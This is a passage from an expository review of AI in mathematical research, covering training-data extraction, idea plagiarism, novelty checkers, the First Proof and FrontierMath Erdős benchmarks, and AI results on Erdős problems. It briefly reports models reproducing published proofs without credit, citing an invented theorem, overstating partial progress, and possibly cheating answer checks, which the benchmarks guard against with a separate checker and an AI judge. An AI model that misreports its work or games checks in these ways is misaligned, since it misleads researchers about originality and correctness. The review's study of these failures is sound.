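The model trained without worked examples may have scored zero because it didn't know how to present an answer, even if it knew the arithmetic, since only the worked examples had the same layout as the test. The small effect of deleting code seems to conflict with the finding by Ruis and colleagues that code is unusually influential in reasoning, but code may help at an earlier stage of training. Lee and colleagues trained small models on either code or web text, then gave both the same short arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 test problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26.

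The method and models differ from those in the Cohere study, whose main conclusions are about types of documents, not individual ones. But the result is still a reason to distrust any claim that a particular paper produced a particular answer.

### Getting stored text back out

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a training text that isn't in its prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that when a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage this way, it must have stored the passage, because the text could not have come from anywhere else.

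Commercial models have stored some books almost completely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, though the settings differed too much for a fair ranking. The novel is an extreme case, as most of the team's experiments with books under copyright recovered 10% or less.

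In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) modified DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and then recovered up to 85–90% of some books from them. That figure counts matches as short as five words. In the larger of their two main experiments, matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the recovered text, and matches of 50 words or more only 5.6%. Still, some unbroken passages were longer than 460 words, which can't be coincidence.

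The team also searched for the reproduced passages in two open collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages were in neither, although 80 of the 81 books were in known pirated collections. An outsider who searched only the open web would have mistaken most of these passages for original writing.

Short matches can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, half from the model's training data and half from articles that appeared after training ended. The table shows how often the model continued a passage word for word.

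| Length of continuation | Passages from training | New passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model can't have memorised the new passages, so its success with them measures how predictable such text is. Predictability would account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at ten tokens, but it accounts for very little at 50.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of predictable text, including a list of American presidents with their dates and a run of letters from the alphabet. Cooper and colleagues reply that such cases don't make extraction unreliable in general, because a comparison with similar unseen text shows how much a model could have predicted without having seen the text. They add that near-copies of the supposedly unseen text may have been in the training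 data. For a mathematical proof, a fair comparison would use new proofs of similar theorems in similar notation, because much of a proof's wording is standard.

A model may also have memorised a text that nobody manages to extract. By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would likely come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Identifying the model whose answers another model trained on has a similar limit. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), later finetuning can make the earlier source impossible to recover with the methods it tested, so failing to detect a source does not show that it wasn't used.

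### Copied ideas in AI-written research

An AI system can take a paper's method without copying any of its wording. Feinberg School of Medicine's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary that presents this as the greater concern now that software can easily rephrase text.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) is the best-known audit. Earlier evaluations had asked experts how novel and feasible AI-generated research ideas seemed. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to search for existing work resembling each of 50 AI-generated research documents and to score the similarity from 1 to 5. The highest scores went to documents whose methods matched an earlier paper's step for step or borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources whether they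 agreed with the experts.

The source authors confirmed the overlap for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including unconfirmed cases raises the share to 36%. Because the sample is small, the margin of error for the 24% runs from about 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge a risk of confirmation bias, since the instructions could have encouraged the experts to see copying where there was only similarity. Asking the source authors is a useful check, though they may tend to see their own ideas in other people's work. But an expert who doesn't know the relevant paper will miss the overlap, so even the 36% could be too low.

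The team behind AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that generates and writes up research, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Experts could test this by searching human-written proposals for overlaps under the same instructions. The reply bears more on blame than on originality, because a proposal that repeats a published method isn't new, whether its author copied the method or failed to find it. Some cases are hard to classify. The researcher Byeongjun Park described AI-written manuscripts whose methods closely resembled Park's own, but not closely enough to count as plagiarism.

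Automatic detectors did badly in Gupta and Pruthi's controlled tests. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an AI tool that searches scientific papers, caught none of the copied proposals. Methods that combined a literature search with a language model caught 51% to 69% of them.

### Software that checks for novelty

Many AI research systems now check their own ideas against earlier papers and discard any that seem old. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven such checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They had an AI model disguise 95 recent machine-learning papers as 380 new proposals. The mildest disguises changed only the voice, while the most thorough started from a different theory and rearranged the whole proposal. Each check compared a proposal with up to 20 papers, once with the source paper included and once without it. They also ran the checks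 on 400 AI-generated ideas that were not in the earlier literature but that researchers later published, at least in part.

The table shows four of the seven checks, along with the team's own, ClaimNov.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, source present | Disguised papers rejected, source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96% |
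| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw's word-overlap check | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so its perfect detection rate is almost worthless. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and looks for each one in earlier papers. It did well both at catching disguised papers and at accepting the others, though the difference between it and CoI-Agent was small enough that it could be chance. The test made the search easy by including the source among 20 candidates, so the systems didn't have to search the whole literature. The same AI model also wrote the disguises and judged them, which may have improved the checks' results.

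Tracing a single borrowed idea was much harder. The team collected 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. ClaimNov ranked that paper first among 20 candidates for 21% of the submissions. Choosing the paper whose text was most similar to the whole proposal did better, at 37%. Some reviewers may have named the wrong paper, but both figures are far below the 97% for fully disguised papers. Tracing the sources of a proof that combines ideas from several papers is more like this harder test.

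In mathematics, this kind of tracing still depends on people reading the papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a review of AI proofs of randomly sampled conjectures. The researchers had tried to exclude conjectures with known solutions, but a surprising number had been solved in a revised version of the original preprint or in a later preprint by someone else. Of nine AI proofs of conjectures that a later preprint had settled, three included an independent argument. The lack of one in the other six doesn't show that the model copied, because people working on the same conjecture often try the same natural idea. Comparing each preprint's date with the model's training cutoff would rule out learning from it in some cases.

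In one case from the same project, the sources were known. The AI made three passes at the conjectures, and the researchers found that 7 of the 11 proofs from the third pass used partial results from the first two without acknowledging them. They could tell only because they had kept the earlier attempts, whereas training leaves no record in a model of which paper an idea came from.

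## Tests on unpublished and unsolved research problems

Researchers can test models on problems whose solutions no model could have read, instead of tracing an answer to its source. These problems can come from mathematicians who have proved a result but not yet made it public, or they can be problems that nobody has solved.

| | Unpublished solution | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| How a solution could still be in the training data | The author has overlooked a copy online | Everyone has overlooked a published solution |
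| Is there a solution within reach? | Yes | Often unknown |
| How hard is it? | The author knows how long it took | Past failures are the only guide |
| Who checks the answer? | Experts, who can compare it with the author's proof | A computer, or experts with nothing to compare it with |
| After the test | The organisers publish the solution and need new problems | The problem stays usable until someone solves it |

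Using unpublished or unsolved problems does not keep related work out of the training data. The biggest difference between the two is that a model that fails on a problem with an unpublished eight-page proof has missed something a person found, while one that fails on an unsolved problem has done no worse than everyone else.

### First Proof's public challenge

First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, tests AI on research problems whose solutions are unpublished. In February 2026 it posted ten problems with encrypted answers and gave the public a week to try them with AI. According to *First Proof* (2026), the project's introductory paper, most of the problems came from lemmas (intermediate results) in larger works whose main theorems were beyond the AI systems of the time. The test therefore covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and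 the framework.

The deadline was meant to limit human help. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, had needed more than a week to solve her own problem with a coauthor.

The organisers had tried the problems on AI models beforehand to check that the answers weren't in the training data. Even so, a partial proof of one problem soon turned up on an old page of Martin Hairer's website, which the Wayback Machine had archived. Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, had contributed the problem and overlooked the page. Trying a problem on a model can't show that the answer is absent from its training data, because a model can fail to use a text it was trained on.

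The results were hard to assess because participants ran their own systems and nobody verified how much they had helped those systems. Hundreds of people joined an online discussion of the challenge, many with proofs they couldn't check themselves. Williams said a model would produce a confident solution about 90% of the time, whether or not it was right. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the models solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy". OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* discloses that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Any success on those problems depends partly on human judgment.

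### Four systems and thirty referees

The organisers ran all the systems themselves in the second round, which ended in June 2026. Nature described this round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked each contributor for a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system that might keep the conversation, and wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. In April, several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, tried the problems with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because the models had reduced one to a known result and found a paper that nearly settled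 the other. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final test.

Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help, though they could fetch papers from the internet. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to break a problem into steps and check the work.

They produced 39 solutions, because server errors at OpenAI left one harness without an answer to one problem. Thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two referees. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A mathematical flaw counted as minor only if the referee would trust an expert to repair it without a second check. A correct proof could not rank below minor revisions, even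 if its writing or citations were bad.

| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing grade (flawless or minor revisions) from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, points out that no single system scored 70%. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 19 were rejected. One attempt at one problem cost between $8 and $951. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $23 per solved problem and ProofCouncil about $531, but ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT didn't. Momus's low score is partly due to technical faults that corrupted some of its runs.

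The time that people had needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

| Subject of the problem | Human effort, as reported by the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 of 4 |
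| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the lattice problem for $11. Comparing this with the two contributors' months of work is unfair to them, because they were working on a larger conjecture and had to find the statement as well as prove it, while the AI systems were given the finished statement. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what a crucial lemma should say is often much harder than proving it.

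### Borrowed proofs and new ones

One problem in the second round was very similar to a published theorem. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he posed a version in which the band consists of flat triangles that can change shape in certain ways, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years.

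Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, and both ProofCouncil and Moonshot reused its labels T, B, D and H without citing it. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for a different part of the argument. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism. The new solution had been kept secret, but its decisive idea was already in the published paper. The solutions alone don't show whether the systems drew on the paper from their training data or downloaded it during the test.

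Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news report on the round, quotes Williams as saying that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but were further from published work in subject and method. The von Neumann algebra problem doesn't fit this explanation well. Its contributors described their proof as an analogue of a published argument about groups, and referees found that two systems had a workable strategy but couldn't carry out the technical steps. With only ten problems, it is hard to tell whether the systems failed because a problem was far from published work or because it was difficult in other ways.

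Some solutions contained new mathematics. ProofCouncil's solution to the problem on stochastic equations used a different approach from the contributors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution, which cost $313, essentially flawless.

A second case, from probability, is less clear-cut. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight kept is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The contributors had proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the problem to an old conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed the connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k of at least 6, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees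 judged the 2/k result new and passed the solution. Neither answer is complete, so the pass was for a correct new contribution to a problem that is still partly open.

Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed. Such errors make originality hard to judge, since a reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper might have credited three AI systems with his idea. In one failed solution, ChatGPT deduced the answer to the metric geometry problem, contributed by Larry Guth, from a theorem it attributed to one of his earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. Referees also found that many solutions covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hard ones.

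### The third round

First Proof tested five systems in October 2026 on ten new problems, this time ones whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. Referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

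*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and a harness called MerLean solved four. Siege, which Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none.

Each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, according to a press release by First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra's entire run cost $36, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Citations had improved but were still often poor. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

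OpenAI's model went from five correct solutions in the first round to seven in the second. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, although it might well have had seven in June without the server errors. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring had changed. Ten problems are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar problems, a score of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

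### Open problems with answers a program can check

Open problems have no answer key, so some benchmarks use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For instance, a computer may be unable to find the two large primes that were multiplied to give a number, but it can quickly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two such benchmarks.

HorizonMath has 101 problems. Some require constructing an object that nobody has constructed or improving on the best known value of some quantity. Others require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate numerically. The benchmark accepts a formula if its value matches the known digits, which is strong evidence that the formula is correct but not proof. A model could cheat by writing out the digits or calculating them numerically, so an AI judge rejects such answers.

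FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with a program to check solutions. The organisers removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not have accepted correct solutions. They estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which would limit the highest possible score to between 60% and 90%.

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so neither benchmark could include them.

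### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open conjectures, avoids this restriction by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. Bloom selected the problems from 652 listed as open on the website he runs. He chose those he considered most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already written 50 of the statements in Lean for an open library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked them.

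A program called Comparator checks each submission. It rejects proofs that prove a subtly different statement, assume extra axioms, or redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. It runs separately from the model's workspace, so the model can't tamper with the result.

In the first results, each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none. GPT-6 Astra could spend more than $300 because the test software charged it at an older model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third conjecture, which it had disproved at a cost of $405.

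Repeated runs suggest that GPT-6 Astra's two successes, against none for the other four models, were not luck. It resolved one of the two conjectures in all six completed attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. A model with the same ability would almost certainly have resolved both, so the other four were probably weaker on these problems at that budget.

Repeated attempts and larger budgets raised the number of conjectures GPT-6 Astra had resolved to five. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the others without resolving any. All this cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

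GPT-6 Astra also solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third round, at less than $4 each. Much of the difference from its results on Bloom's selection must come from how the organisers chose the problems. First Proof's contributors had already found short proofs for all of theirs, whereas most of Bloom's had resisted mathematicians for decades. A success rate on "research problems" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how they were chosen.

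Adamczewski and Bloom had reason to doubt that their offline library of papers would help the models, because Adamczewski had tried the same library on OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about number sequences, and found that it made no difference to accuracy. A more elaborate agent, which could delegate work and keep notes, did no better than a basic one. Published papers may still be useful to a model. The models had probably trained on many of the same papers, so the library may have offered little new. The conjectures may also have needed little outside knowledge, or the models may have searched badly.

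### Why a formal proof can be too much to ask

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero because it can't write it in Lean within the budget. A human author can cite a standard theorem in one line, but a model working in Lean can do so only if the theorem is in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Otherwise, the model must prove the theorem from what is there. Adamczewski and Bloom note that rebuilding a missing theorem can take more work than the original argument, and that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

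The format also gives no credit for partial answers. If someone proved that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer, but it would score zero. Under such a rule, ProofCouncil's answer to the probability problem in First Proof and the contributors' own answer would also have scored zero.

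OpenAI's October 2026 release gives a rough idea of how often results come without a formal proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, of which 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Some of the rest covered only special cases, and OpenAI may not have tried to formalise everything, so the share of correct proofs that a Lean-only test would miss is unknown. Measuring it would require experts to grade ordinary written proofs of the same conjectures.

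First Proof uses human graders, who can assess work in fields that Mathlib barely covers and give credit for a good idea with a repairable gap. However, each new system needs another round of refereeing.

### What an unpublished solution is worth

An unpublished solution is valuable as a test item because organisers can grade against it and no model has had access to it. Producing one takes a lot of expert work. Contributors to First Proof's second round had to find a suitable result, write it up in full, respond to a referee and keep it away from most AI tools. They also agreed not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026.

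Abouzaid and colleagues mention "modest research funding" for each referee but don't give an amount. They mention no fee for contributing a problem. The funds came from foundations and from donations by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems First Proof has tested. The organisers say that none of the companies' money goes to the editorial board.

Contributors could still publish their results afterwards, and six of the ten second-round problems belong to forthcoming papers. The problems lost most of their value as test items on the day the organisers posted the contributors' solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports, because models could then find the answers online and later models could train on them.

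Researchers who reuse the problems therefore have to hide the answers again. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports running the third-round problems offline and removing the contributors' notes, which hinted at the solutions. These steps work only for models that finished training before the release. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for the errors that referees had found in the second-round solutions. The researchers blocked GitHub and First Proof's website and checked which pages the systems had visited.

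A list of open problems loses its value as a test more gradually, because each solution makes only one problem unusable. But AI systems tend to solve the problems that suit them first, so the remaining problems are increasingly ones AI has already failed to solve. First Proof has to replace its whole set for each round, and plans the next one for January 2027.

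## The record of AI on Erdős's open problems

Erdős posed many of the open problems that AI systems have since solved. He raised questions in his more than 1,500 papers and in letters to other mathematicians, often offering a cash prize for a solution. Specialists have checked many of the AI solutions to see whether someone had already solved the problem, so these problems provide an unusually full record of how often an apparently new solution really is new.

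### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023 for his own use, because he struggled to track which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the list on a website, erdosproblems.com, mainly so he could reach it from anywhere. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, so Bloom had to interpret what he meant. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where amateurs, students and professors began working on problems together. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

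A problem is "open" on the site if Bloom knows of no paper that solves it. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke say this roughly means that at least one professional searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. A published solution can still go unnoticed. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students, then found that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

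The label therefore covers famous conjectures that specialists have worked on for decades, questions that hardly anyone has looked at, and questions whose answers have already appeared in a journal.

### The ten "solutions" of October 2025

In October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and stopped at #339. Suppose A is a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive share of all numbers. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney thought the problem looked too approachable to still be open. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and its first answer pointed to a published solution. Finding that solution by hand would have been slow, because the problem comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other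 problems and is cited by about 700 later works.

Sawhney contacted Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, and they asked GPT-5 about every problem marked open. Each prompt contained a link or a screenshot and an instruction to look for a solution online despite the label. They found published solutions to ten problems, including #339, and notable partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

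The first public announcement was accurate. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "solved" Erdős problem #339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts. Sellke then posted about ten problems "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, described the ten as "previously unsolved".

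Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about. The mistake was to assume that problems listed as open were unsolved. Nusca's (2025) *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* reports that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Weil said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

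The embarrassment drew attention away from how good the search had been. Problem #515 concerns a certain integral of a function of complex numbers. A 1984 paper settles it by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or his problem. Problem #1043 is whether a certain kind of region of the plane must cast a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. A brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper shows that it need not, by giving an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. The comment relies mainly on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

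In one case the model also had to supply a step. Problem #750 is to find a graph (a network of points and links) that can't be coloured with any finite number of colours without giving two linked points the same colour. Every group of m points must also contain nearly m/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper contains a graph of this kind in which nearly all of any m points split into two groups with no links inside either. GPT-5 added that the larger of these groups gives the nearly m/2 unlinked points the problem requires. The step is easy, but it isn't in the paper, and an ordinary search engine couldn't have supplied it.

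### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes the outcome of every batch of answers, including the bad ones. The team's system, Aletheia, wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language and used an AI checker to discard the ones that looked wrong. Mathematicians then reviewed the rest.

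| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried, 2–9 December 2025 | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

The checker accepted more than two wrong answers for every right one. Feng and colleagues report no grades for the 488 answers it rejected, so the number of correct solutions among them is unknown.

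Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one. Many of these misreadings were understandable, because the team hadn't told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses. Others came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For #75, Aletheia solved a nontrivial problem exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts explained that he had misstated it. A Lean proof wouldn't have caught the error, since it would have been a valid proof of the wrong statement.

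The 13 useful answers fell into four groups.

| What Aletheia produced | Problems |
|---|---|
| A new solution | #652, #1051 |
| A new answer to one part of a problem | #654, #1040 |
| A correct solution that people then found elsewhere | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
| A reference to a published solution | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

Nine of the 13 answers therefore already existed, and the four new ones amount to 0.6% of the problems tried. Feng and colleagues think that none of the four would make a research paper alone and that some are at the level of student exercises. Problem #654 asks whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on one axis, at plus and minus powers of 3, and half on the other, at plus and minus powers of 2. Each point then has at most about 3n/4 different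 distances to the others. The construction is so simple that the team wonders how carefully anyone had thought about the question.

They rate #1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, as slightly less trivial, and they later generalised it in a separate paper with further help from AI. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's first proof as correct, but the fifth objected to a step presented as standard. The five never agreed, so the published proof comes from another run.

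Finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question was the longest and most laborious step, harder than checking the mathematics. The team at one point counted nine new solutions. That number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts, and fell again after the paper came out. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

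### Reproducing a source without naming it

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for signs that it had copied the four solutions that people later found elsewhere, and found none. But the logs can't show what Aletheia had absorbed in training. They call the danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a system reproduces something it learned in training without crediting the source.

Feng and colleagues' most suspicious case is #1089, which concerns how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians, both named Bannai, had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia's reasoning mentions the paper's sequel many times but never the paper itself. Feng's team thinks Aletheia very likely reproduced the earlier answer without acknowledging it.

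Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had already posted Aletheia's construction for #935 in a November 2025 comment on a different problem. The comment appeared after the underlying model's training cutoff, and according to its logs Aletheia didn't open the page, so it can't have copied van Doorn. It may still have learned the method from someone else, because the argument uses facts about a classical equation that are well known to experts.

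Aletheia's solution to #397 may have come from an exam. The problem is to determine whether only finitely many products of different central binomial coefficients can be equal, where a central binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many examples. In the smallest, the coefficients for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49. The problem is essentially the same as one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, which a forum commenter had called "too easy". Finding the solution independently is not hard for a person or a model, so the match is weak evidence of copying.

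A clearer example of reproduction comes from outside Erdős's list. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model's first response contained an argument for a wrong answer and a claim that one of them had asked the question on a website and received that answer. When they challenged it, the model produced an elegant proof that a certain quantity is at least n/2, rounded down. They then found, without AI, a construction that reaches this bound.

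The two researchers believed they had a new theorem until they learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper. The researchers knew the subject well, but they still mistook a published result for a new one after a conversation whose false starts and late breakthrough looked like discovery.

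### Problems #333, #728 and #1196

The cases so far range from finding a paper to proving its result again. Across three later problems, the claims of originality grew stronger over about four months.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to #333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem asks, roughly, whether every sufficiently sparse set of numbers can be covered by sums of pairs from an even smaller set. Barreto believed that this was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the matter in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman, which predates the question. Aletheia had also repeated the paper's argument, but it cited the paper in its last line, so Feng and colleagues could correct the claim quickly.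 An AI solution to #897 also turned out to be essentially identical to a published one.

Barreto and Price had their first lasting success on 4 January 2026 with #728, an open problem about when certain numbers are divisible by others. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. Another AI tool, Aristotle, checked the proof in Lean. Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. Nobody could find the result itself in print, but people found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work and seems to draw on the mathematician Carl Pomerance's.

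Problem #1196 is the strongest of these cases. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set A a score,

f(A) = the sum of 1 / (a log a) over all a in A

which is about 0.91 for this example. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is at least x, the highest possible score approaches 1 or less as x grows. The best result before 2026 was a limit of about 1.399, due to Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University. In April 2026 Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof.

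Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, rewrote the idea as a random walk. From a number n, the walk divides by a prime power q with probability

Λ(q) / log n

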